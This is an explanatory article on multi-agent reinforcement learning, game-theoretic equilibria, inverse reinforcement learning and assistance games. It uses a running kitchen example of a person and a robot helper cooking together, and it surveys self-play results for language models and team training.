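# Multi-agent reinforcement learning, cooperative inference and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

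## Background: rewards, policies and games played over time

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that share one environment and learn from numerical rewards by trial and error. Cooperative inference is a theory of teaching in which the teacher picks examples based on what the learner will conclude from them, and the learner takes into account that the teacher chose them this way. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), later called the assistance game, is a model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal when only the person knows it. A kitchen example is enough to introduce the few concepts that all three build on.

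The kitchen example comes from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). A person and a robot helper prepare a meal from bread, meat and tomatoes. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat. Tomato soup takes one portion of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At every step, each of them prepares one portion of an ingredient or does nothing. They earn a reward of 1 if they end up with the right meal and 0 otherwise.

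### One agent, nothing hidden

Suppose the person has asked for a sandwich and left the room, so that the helper works alone. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the number of portions of each ingredient on the counter. An action is what the helper does in one step. The reward is a number that follows each action, here 0 until the sandwich is complete and then 1. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of these states, actions and rewards, together with a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out the standard version, in which the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action. This is partly a result of how the state is defined. If the order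 in which the ingredients arrived affected the meal, the state would have to include that order.

The agent's aim is to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A helper working alone finishes the sandwich on the third step, for a return of 0.81 if γ = 0.9. Two agents working together finish it on the second step, which raises the return to 0.9. One can also interpret γ as the probability that the task continues after each step.

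A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is best from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor chance. Two equations pin it down. Write Q(s, a) for the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) for the return from the best action in s:

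Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′), summed over s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

An agent that has T and the reward function R can start from arbitrary guesses and apply the equations over and over until the numbers settle. That is planning. In reinforcement learning the agent typically has neither, and improves its policy from the rewards it actually receives. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, is the simplest method to follow by hand. After each step the agent shifts its estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

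new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γV(s′))

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves an estimate. If every estimate starts at zero and α = 0.5, the estimate for the last action rises to 0.5 the first time the helper happens to reach a finished sandwich. The next time it takes the same route, the estimate for the action before that rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, even though that action earned no reward itself. Repeated updates pass credit back from the reward to the steps that led to it. The estimates converge on the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough. The helper must therefore sometimes take actions it currently rates lower, because its estimates may be wrong.

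### Hidden information

The person is now back in the kitchen and wants either a sandwich or soup, but doesn't say which. The helper can see the counter but not the recipe. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent doesn't see the full state and instead receives observations, whose probabilities depend on its action and the resulting state. Malik and colleagues point out that the kitchen fits this form as long as the person chooses ingredients based only on the desired recipe and the counter, without considering the helper. The person is then part of the environment, and each thing the person picks up is an observation.

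What the agent carries from step to step is a belief, a probability distribution over the possible states. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over previous states s gives the probability that the world will be in state s′ after action a, before the observation is taken into account. The factor O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observation o if the new state is s′. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

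The desired recipe never changes, so in the kitchen the prediction step leaves it alone and only the observation matters. Say the helper starts at even odds. A person who wants soup needs all three ingredients and is equally likely to begin with any of them, so the chance of a tomato first is 1/3. A person who wants a sandwich takes a tomato only by a slip, say one time in sixteen. The person takes a tomato, and

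P(soup | tomato) = (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/2) = 16/19 ≈ 0.84.

Bread would have been much weaker evidence, because both meals need it. The probability of soup would have slipped from 0.5 to about 0.42.

The agent keeps a whole distribution over states because a single best guess would hide its uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If the robot kept only the likelier floor, it would have no reason to look for a sign on the wall. Once the agent has properly computed the full distribution, called its belief, no further detail of its history would help it earn more reward. A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, which is a large part of why POMDPs are hard to solve.

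A POMDP also treats gathering information like any other action. Asking a question delays the task but improves later choices. Suppose the person took bread and the helper assigns probability 0.42 to soup. A tomato would ruin a sandwich, and a second portion of bread would ruin a soup. Meat belongs in both, so the helper can fetch it and watch what the person does next.

### A second agent

Each recipe takes exactly one portion of meat, and the person may be reaching for it too. What the helper should do depends on what the person is about to do, and the person may be thinking about the helper in the same way. An MDP cannot represent this, because everything outside the agent follows fixed rules. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, called that view solipsistic and introduced a more general model, the Markov game, to machine learning. A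 Markov game has a set of states and, for each player, a set of actions and a reward function. The current state and all players' actions together determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state. Each player tries to maximise its own discounted return.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning only later that game theorists already knew the Markov game as a stochastic game and had convergence results for it in 1953, four years before the MDP appeared. An MDP is a Markov game in which all players but one have only one choice.

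Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, such as the kitchen, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly align and partly conflict.

To see what a solution might look like, take the recipe out of doubt for a moment. Both players know that the meal is soup, and all that is missing is one portion of meat and one tomato. Each must fetch one of the two, at the same moment. Their shared reward is:

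| | Helper fetches meat | Helper fetches tomato |
|---|---|---|
| Person fetches meat | 0 | 1 |
| Person fetches tomato | 1 | 0 |

A player's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward when the other players' policies are fixed. If the person always fetches the meat, the helper's best response is to fetch the tomato. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. The table has two equilibria in which the players split the work, one for each way of splitting it. In a third, each player tosses a fair coin to decide what to fetch. They succeed half the time, and neither can improve on that alone. So an equilibrium can be a poor outcome even for players who want exactly the same thing, and a list of the equilibria doesn't settle which one to play.

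If the other player's policy is fixed, it can be treated as part of the environment, and finding a best response is then a familiar problem. The POMDP above treated the person this way. The approach fails when the other player is also learning, because the environment then changes while the learner trains. Littman warned that training two Q-learners against each other has no mathematical guarantee and tends to reach a state where both stop improving too early, although some researchers had reported remarkable successes with this method. According to the retrospective, it may not even be meaningful to ask for a general solution to games that are not zero-sum.

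### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) tries to infer the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first IRL algorithms for MDPs and found a problem they called degeneracy, which is that a great many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. In the kitchen, a person who puts down bread may want a sandwich, or soup, or just bread. More data does not solve this problem, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*.

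Ng and Russell used a heuristic to choose among rewards, preferring those under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead assigned a prior probability to each reward function, treated every observed action as evidence and updated by Bayes' rule, as the helper did with its two recipes. They also proved that an agent that must choose a policy based on its current belief minimizes its expected loss by acting optimally for the average reward function under that belief. They tested their method on randomly generated MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, using deliberately imperfect demonstrators such as a Q-learner stopped before it had found the best policy. The method's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

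An update of this kind needs a likelihood: how probable is this action, if that is what the person wants? The one-in-sixteen slip was such a number. The usual source for it is Boltzmann rationality, a model of people as noisily rational choosers. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability of choosing option c from a set of options is

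P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)), summed over all options c′

where r(c) is the reward the option leads to and β is the rationality parameter. Inside a longer task Q(s, a) takes the place of r(c). At β = 0 every option is equally likely, whatever the person wants. As β grows towards infinity, the probability of anything but a best option goes to zero.

Apply this to the person's first ingredient, ignoring discounting and assuming the person completes the meal correctly afterwards. For someone who wants a sandwich, bread and meat keep the reward of 1 within reach and a tomato forfeits it, so the chance of a tomato is 1 / (2e^β + 1). For someone who wants soup it is 1/3 at any β. The helper's conclusion then depends heavily on the β it assumes:

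| β | Chance of a tomato from someone who wants a sandwich | Belief in soup after seeing a tomato |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.003 | 0.99 |
| infinity | 0 | 1 |

The row for β = 2 is the earlier example. In the top row, the helper learns nothing from watching. In the bottom row, a single tomato reduces the probability of the sandwich to zero. If the tomato was a slip, no later evidence can correct the error, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

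Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from satisficing, Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for an option that is good enough. They fix how far the person falls short of the best reward on average and assume nothing else about the choice, which formally means taking the distribution with the greatest entropy. A larger shortfall gives a lower β. The formula also has a long history outside AI. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that for a choice between two options it is the Bradley–Terry model. It also satisfies Luce's axiom, by which the odds between two options do not depend on what other options are available. This property is convenient but not always plausible. For example, if someone is making a sandwich from two identical loaves and some meat, and all three are equally good to start with, the formula makes them twice as likely to start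 with bread as with meat.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the model as the standard account of human choice in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons of an AI model's outputs. They usually use one fixed β to account for all the noise in those comparisons.

The Boltzmann model's weak point is that it treats human errors as noise, when some are systematic. If a person always underestimates how many tomatoes a soup needs, an observer using the model will infer that they like thin soup. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists systematic errors that psychologists have documented, including loss aversion and framing effects, and argues for modelling people as making rational use of limited time and thought. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022)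 apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single choices, so that one person's errors can be correlated. They also infer that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, inverting it cannot recover the correct reward. The model also doesn't describe someone who is still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that β captures a failure to optimise, and has to add a separate account of how the person's own estimate of the reward improves.

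A deeper ambiguity arises because only the product of β and the reward enters the formula. A person who wants a sandwich and has β = 2 behaves exactly like one who wants to avoid a sandwich but, with β = −2, reliably fails. The second explanation is implausible, but behaviour alone cannot rule it out. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out such alternatives, so inferring what someone wants also requires assumptions about people.

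### Three questions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how agents can learn together when each one's learning changes the problem the others face. Cooperative inference is about how one mind informs another. The person in the kitchen has so far cooked as if nobody were watching. But someone who wants soup and knows the helper is watching has a reason to start with the tomato, which raises the helper's belief that they want soup to 0.84, rather than with bread, which lowers it to 0.42. A helper that expects such hints should then treat the tomato as stronger evidence of soup than the table implies. CIRL studies how a machine can serve a goal it does not know, when it has to act before it is sure of the goal and the person can adjust to what it has and hasn't understood.

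## Opposed rewards and shared rewards

One bargaining game is enough to show how opposed, shared and mixed rewards differ. In Deal or No Deal, two players exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each player has private point values for the items, and both score nothing if they fail to agree on a split. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, changed the rewards and left the other rules alone. If the first player collects X points and the second collects Y, the first player's reward is

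R₁ = X + λY

and the second player's is Y + λX. At λ = −1 the two rewards cancel in every outcome, so the game is zero-sum. At λ = 1 both players receive X + Y, so this is a common-payoff game. At λ = 0 each player keeps its own points. That is a mixed-motive game, because the players compete for items but both need a deal.

Two players' interests are fully opposed whenever their rewards add up to a constant, even if that constant isn't zero. If a chess player gets 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, the two players' rewards always total 1. Subtracting ½ from each reward makes the total zero without changing how either player should play. When interests are fully opposed, an agent can play optimally, in the sense of maximizing its worst-case expected reward, without knowing anything about the other player.

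### The minimax theorem

*Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) introduces the main result with rock-paper-scissors. A player who has to reveal a move first will lose. If the player only has to reveal the probability of each move, playing each with probability 1/3 leaves the opponent no advantage from going second, because every reply wins, loses and draws equally often.

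John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such protection exists in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected reward when the first player uses policy x and the second uses policy y. The minimax theorem is the equation

max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y))

The left side of the equation is the first player's expected reward when they commit to a policy and the opponent replies, and the right side is their expected reward when the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal if players can randomise, so committing first is no disadvantage. This shared quantity is called the value of the game, and it is 0 for rock-paper-scissors.

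Roughgarden's proof writes each player's problem as a linear program. The first player looks for probabilities x and the largest number v such that x earns at least v against every action of the opponent. The opponent looks for probabilities y and the smallest number w such that no action of the first player earns more than w against y. The two programs are duals, so they have the same optimum, and v = w. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently, so they can also find these policies efficiently. Roughgarden presents evidence that no efficient method exists for finding an equilibrium in general two-player games.

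A policy that does as well as possible in the worst case is a maximin policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, two policies form an equilibrium exactly when each is a maximin policy for its player. It also doesn't matter which equilibrium a player has in mind. Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria. Then

u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂)

The first inequality holds because y₁ is the opponent's best response to x₁, so switching to y₂ cannot reduce the first player's reward. The second holds because x₂ is the best response to y₂. Swapping the two equilibria gives the same chain in the opposite direction, so all of these numbers are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and x₁ and y₂ together form another equilibrium, a property called interchangeability. Interchangeability generally fails when rewards are not opposed, but *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014)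 proves that it holds in certain games between a defender and an attacker whose rewards don't sum to zero.

An agent with a maximin policy therefore needs no model of its opponent. It will get at least the value of the game, on average, against any opponent, including one following a different equilibrium, and the opponent's mistakes can only help it. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), an AI agent picks the branch of a game where it expects a reward of 3 against a perfect opponent, but gets 7 because the human opponent makes the wrong move.

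An optimal policy provides this guarantee but may fail to take advantage of even a very weak opponent, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a doctoral thesis, points out. In rock paper scissors, a player who chooses each move equally often will only break even against someone who always plays rock, though always playing paper would win every round.

### Exploitability

The minimax theorem also gives a measure of how far a policy is from optimal, called exploitability. It is the value of the game minus the policy's expected reward against its worst-case opponent. For example, if a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the opponent's best reply is to always play paper, which wins half of the rounds and loses a quarter. The player loses 0.25 per round on average, so the exploitability is 0.25. A policy with zero exploitability is part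 of an equilibrium.

Exploitability measures only the worst case. In the thesis's example, a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Tournament results would distinguish the two programs, but they depend on who takes part and can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

Computing the exact worst case is also impractical in a large game. Researchers can instead freeze the policy and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent to beat it. The result is only a lower bound on how badly the policy can lose, because a better-trained opponent might find a bigger weakness.

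### Two optimal players who earn nothing

A common-payoff game always has a best joint policy. In a one-step game, this is the joint action with the largest reward in the table, and it is an equilibrium because no player can increase the reward by changing only their own action. In a longer game where every player sees the full state, the team can be treated as a single agent that chooses all the actions, and the best joint policy can be found by solving the resulting MDP. Difficulties arise when the players have to choose their parts of the joint policy separately.

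Recall the soup that still needs one portion of meat and one tomato. Under plan A the person fetches the meat and the helper fetches the tomato. Under plan B they swap. Their shared reward is:

| | Helper follows plan A | Helper follows plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows plan A | 1 | 0 |
| Person follows plan B | 0 | 1 |

Both plans are optimal, but their parts are not interchangeable. If the person follows A and the helper follows B, both fetch meat and the soup fails. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Boutilier's *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* examined how separate agents can coordinate their policies in multi-step tasks, which he modeled as multiagent Markov decision processes.

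Maximin play is not much use in this game. A player who tosses a fair coin between the plans gets an expected reward of 0.5 whatever the other player does. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) explains that a guarantee like this exists in any game, because a player can always plan for an imaginary opponent who wants to minimise its reward. But the partner in the kitchen also wants the soup, and planning for an opponent gives up half of the available reward. To do better, a player has to predict what the partner will do.

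An agent that expects its partner to play well can be wrong, and when rewards are shared, the partner's mistake lowers the reward for both. In the cooperative half of Carroll and colleagues' example, an agent picks a branch that gives both players 8 if the human plays well. The human makes the wrong move, and both receive 1, the worst outcome in the game.

Boutilier observed in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* that coordination problems also make it hard to judge earlier decisions. Suppose the two cooks can either attempt the soup or serve a salad that is worth 0.8 for certain. If they have a convention for dividing the work, the soup is worth 1 and they should attempt it. If they toss coins and get only one attempt, the soup is worth 0.5 and they should serve the salad. If they can toss again one step after a failed attempt, the soup's value V satisfies V =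 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V with a discount factor of 0.9, so V ≈ 0.91 and they should attempt the soup. Boutilier added the state of the coordination mechanism to the state of the task, so that agents can account for whether they have already coordinated.

The reward table doesn't determine how hard coordination is in practice. The soup game requires the players to choose differently when its actions are described as ingredients and to choose the same when they are described as plans, although the game is identical. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on both kinds of game. Each model played one round, without communication, with what it knew was a copy of itself. Each player had two to ten actions. A score of 0 stood for the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, 1 for the best joint outcome and −1 for the worst possible outcome.

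Most models scored above zero when they had to match, but several of the smaller ones scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. Two copies that reason the same way tend to give the same answer, which helps them match but makes them fail when they have to differ. Two larger commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the equilibrium score in nearly all types of game.

### What self-play can find

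Self-play seems well suited to zero-sum games because the opponent improves along with the learner. In its simplest form, each player repeatedly learns a best response to the other's latest policy. If the policies stop changing, they are best responses to each other and so form an equilibrium. But they may cycle instead, as in rock-paper-scissors, where rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock. The thesis also describes a game with no hidden information in which the players alternate forever between two pairs of policies, and both the current policy and the average policy remain highly exploitable.

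One remedy is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past policies. It converges in two-player zero-sum games. More recent methods keep the learning policy close to a reference policy. In the experiments in *GARIP* (2026), plain gradient-based self-play spiralled away from the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, while a method that used a running average as its reference reached the equilibrium and stayed there. That method's exploitability was 0.076 in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and 0.074 in the slightly larger Leduc poker.

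Game-playing systems used self-play on a far larger scale. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s. AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero mastered Go and chess, and other programs beat professionals at two-player poker. According to Liao and colleagues, theory guarantees that self-play finds optimal policies in certain two-player zero-sum games, given a large enough model and enough computing power. The guarantee also depends on the learning method, and the thesis notes that several well-known successes used the simple method that may never converge, so the evidence for their strength is mostly empirical.

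OpenAI Five and AlphaStar extended self-play to the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, as *SPADE* (2026) recounts. Carroll and colleagues note that agents of this generation often trained against past versions of themselves. They suspect that these agents cope with human opponents, whom they never met in training, because the games are competitive and unexpected human mistakes therefore help the agent.

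### Language models that play themselves

Researchers also use zero-sum self-play to improve the general reasoning of language models. The rules of the game determine who won, so nobody has to write or grade problems. SPAG (Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used only a word game in which one player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. Its average score on eight mathematics and reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model on 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%.

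Liu and colleagues also trained a model against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it found weaknesses in that one opponent and then learned little more. Throughout training, the self-play model won only 50 to 52% of its games against a slightly older version of itself, as one would expect when both players improve together. The win rate in self-play is therefore useless as a measure of progress.

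The average reward over both sides is equally uninformative, because it is always zero. The training method therefore has to treat the two sides separately. Liu and colleagues compare each result with the average for the same game and side, since moving first is often an advantage. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning, and their responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none.

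*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of games. A language model writes new games inside fixed templates that handle scoring and hidden information. A second model independently implements the same rules, and the researchers reject the game if the two versions ever produce different outcomes. This produced 26 new games and, with the three from *SPIRAL*, 336 variants. A small model improved from 45.5 to 64.9 on 13 benchmarks after first imitating a larger model's self-play and then playing against itself.

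Most of that gain came from imitating the larger model rather than from competition. Imitating it on the new games raised the score to 62.5, about two points higher than the 60.8 reached by imitating it on ordinary reasoning problems. The small model's own self-play then added another 2.4 points.

Some researchers train models directly for unexploitable play, which is a different goal from better reasoning. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a language model proposes policies for both players of a zero-sum game, and its reward is 1 minus their exploitability, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), training with an added penalty for exploitable behaviour brought two small models to zero exploitability in Kuhn poker. Fine-tuning on example games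 alone made the models easier to exploit in every game in the study.

The same training methods also work with shared rewards, but the results are harder to interpret. In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on two competitive games and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They tested its competitive play against equilibrium policies and strong search programs. For Hanabi, they reported only how well the model played with itself, so the results don't show whether it could play with anyone else. In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a zero-sum word game and a shared-reward guessing game. Their method adjusts each update for its likely effect on the other player's next update, and outperformed standard reinforcement learning.

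Liao and colleagues' bargaining experiment is the most direct comparison, and its result seems to be the reverse of what theory predicts. They had GPT-3.5 play itself, fine-tuned it on the dialogues with above-average scores, and repeated this up to ten times. In the cooperative version, the model's average score rose from 0.7 to 12.1 with a copy of itself and from 4.6 to 11.6 with human partners. In the mixed-motive version, its score against humans rose from 0.8 to 4.9. In the zero-sum version, the only one the self-play guarantee could cover, the model did not improve against GPT-4.

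This is less surprising because much of what the model learned was how to follow the rules and complete a deal, which helps with any partner. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games, compared with 91% after cooperative training. Liao and colleagues saw no sign that it had learned negotiating tactics.

The model also has little to learn from the zero-sum version. A player who claims every item can never score below zero, because the opponent must either give up everything or accept no deal, so refusing to share is already an unexploitable policy. Because there were few winning games, Liao and colleagues also trained the model on games that ended in an agreement worth zero, which encouraged it to make deals when it had no reason to.

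### Teams and larger tables

Many games combine opposed and shared rewards. Suppose two raiders attack a fort with two gates and one guard. They get in only if both attack the same gate and the guard is at the other one. If the raiders can secretly toss a single coin to choose a gate for both of them, they succeed half the time whatever the guard does. If each has to toss a separate coin, they pick the same gate half the time and find it unguarded half of those times, so they succeed with probability 1/4. No other pair of separate policies guarantees more.

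If the guard commits first, then whatever probabilities the guard chooses, the raiders can both go to the gate that is less likely to be guarded and succeed at least half the time. The raiders' chance of success is 1/4 if they commit first and 1/2 if the guard does, so the two sides of the minimax equation are no longer equal. The 1/2 also assumes that the raiders pick the same gate, and if the guard is equally likely to be at either one, they face the soup problem again.

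The minimax theorem applies to team games only if each team can act as one player, sharing information and random choices. A team's success is also only weak evidence of teamwork. Mixed teams of people and AI agents have done well at Dota 2 and Capture the Flag, but Carroll and colleagues suspect the AI agents may just have been good individual players.

Sinishaw and colleagues tested smaller language models in teams of two or three copies. With two actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in several types of game. With three actions, nearly all of them did in nearly every type. An agent in a team has to predict how its teammates will divide among the actions, rather than a single partner's choice. The scores excluded zero-sum games between teams, so these results are more about coordination than conflict. The researchers left out the two commercial models because of the cost.

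The guarantees no longer hold with a third player, even if the rewards still sum to zero. Suppose the soup game also has a diner who makes no decisions and receives −2 whenever the cooks succeed. The three rewards are 1, 1 and −2 if the cooks succeed and all zero otherwise, so the game is zero-sum, but the cooks' coordination problem is unchanged. The thesis uses this construction to show that adding one player can turn any game without opposed rewards into a zero-sum game. Equilibria of such games can have different values, and players who follow different equilibria can do arbitrarily badly.

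Poker with more than two players belongs to this class. In an equilibrium no player can gain by changing policy alone, but two players may change at the same time, on purpose or by accident, and leave a third worse off. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker, although it lacked the guarantee that an equilibrium policy provides against a single opponent. According to the thesis, there is no consensus on what an optimal policy should mean in these games.

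## Training a team that shares one reward

In the soup game, both cooks could see the whole counter and knew what every combination of actions would earn. Members of a real team often see only part of the situation and have to learn what works from a reward that depends on what everyone did.

### What private observations cost

The person may see only the fridge, and the helper only the pantry. The usual model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It is a common-payoff Markov game in which the agents might not see the full state. At each step every agent receives its own observation, and its policy maps its past observations to an action. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, and one in which every agent sees the full state is the multiagent Markov decision process that Boutilier studied.

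Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a team can earn at least a given total reward within a given number of steps. For an MDP, a computer can decide this in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Exact methods for POMDPs take exponential time. Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete, which means they are as hard as any problem in NEXP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Therefore, no algorithm can solve all Dec-POMDPs in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a problem of size n.

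An agent with two actions and two possible observations has 2³¹, or about two billion, policies for five steps, because each policy has to specify an action for 31 possible histories. For ten steps it has about 10³⁰⁸. A single agent in a POMDP has just as many policies, but it can summarise its history as a belief and work out the best action for each belief separately. A team member can't do this, because the value of its action depends on what its partner would do after every history the partner might have seen.

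The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to cover a large square grid with tiles when only certain kinds of tile may be next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent the position of one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The team loses a point if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't fit, or if both agents got the same square and named different tiles. Agents that could see both positions would only need to find two tiles that fit together. Since neither knows the other's square, they can be sure of avoiding a loss only by planning a tile for every square in advance, which means solving the whole puzzle. The Dec-POMDP stays small even when the grid is huge, because 40 coin flips are enough to pick two squares from a grid of more than a million squares.

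*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning, attributes the extra difficulty to the lack of a common belief that all agents could act on. A channel that made every observation public would turn the problem back into a POMDP, but messages can take time that the agents could have spent on the task. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problem they studied. They also found useful classes of goal-directed problems solvable in polynomial time. Assistance games avoid the worst case too, because only the human has private information.

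These results concern guaranteed optimal solutions. Learning methods settle for a joint policy that works well, but they have difficulties of their own.

### Partners that keep changing

The simplest way to train a team is to have each agent run its own Q-learning and treat the others as part of the environment. In the soup game, the value of fetching the tomato is then the probability that the person fetches the meat. If the person does this 80% of the time at first and 30% of the time later, the correct value falls from 0.8 to 0.3, even though the kitchen hasn't changed. By the time the helper's estimate has caught up, the person may have changed again in response to the helper. Researchers call this non-stationarity. It removes Q-learning's convergence guarantee and makes old data misleading. Deep Q-learning normally retrains on stored experience, which here records how partners used to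 behave.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, compared independent learners with joint-action learners. A joint-action learner observes its partner's actions, estimates a value for every combination of actions and keeps count of the partner's past choices. In a game that paid 10 for matching actions and 0 otherwise, independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials. Joint-action learners did only slightly better. They had more information, but they still chose actions by averaging each action's estimated value over the partner's likely choices.

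Claus and Boutilier also argued that both kinds of learner converge to an equilibrium in repeated one-step games with a shared reward, provided that they keep exploring at a decreasing rate. The equilibrium may be a poor one, and convergence can be slow because agents that rarely explore take a long time to discover that another action would work better.

### Who earned the reward

When a team shares one reward, working out who contributed what is called the credit assignment problem. Suppose three cooks each add one portion to a stew, and the team's reward is the number of usable portions. If two cooks do well and the third drops a portion on the floor, all three receive 2, so the third cook can't tell from that reward alone that they should do anything differently. They could learn this over many dinners, because their average reward is higher when they don't drop their portion. But the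 reward also varies with the other cooks' luck, so a larger team needs more dinners to learn.

A common remedy is to compare the team's reward with an estimate of what it would have been if only one agent had acted differently. If the careless cook had done nothing, the reward would still have been 2, so that cook's credit is 0. If either of the other cooks had done nothing, the reward would have been 1, so each of them gets a credit of 1. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), a method from 2018, uses this kind of comparison. The comparison helps less when every contribution is essential. If the stew is worthless without all three portions, each cook gets credit for the entire meal.

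### Why cautious choices win

Even two agents with no hidden information can learn to avoid the best joint action. Claus and Boutilier showed this with the climbing game, in which player A chooses a row, player B chooses a column and both receive the number in the table. The averages are the expected rewards when the partner picks each action equally often:

| | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ | A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
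| a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.67 |
| a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.67 |
| B's average | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, for a₀ and b₀. But early in training both players act almost at random, and the −30s make a₀ and b₀ do badly on average. Only a₂ and b₂ have positive averages, so the players in Claus and Boutilier's experiment started with those, earning 5. While A kept playing a₂, B did better with b₁, which raised the reward to 6. A then switched to a₁, which raised it to 7, and the players stayed with a₁ and b₁.

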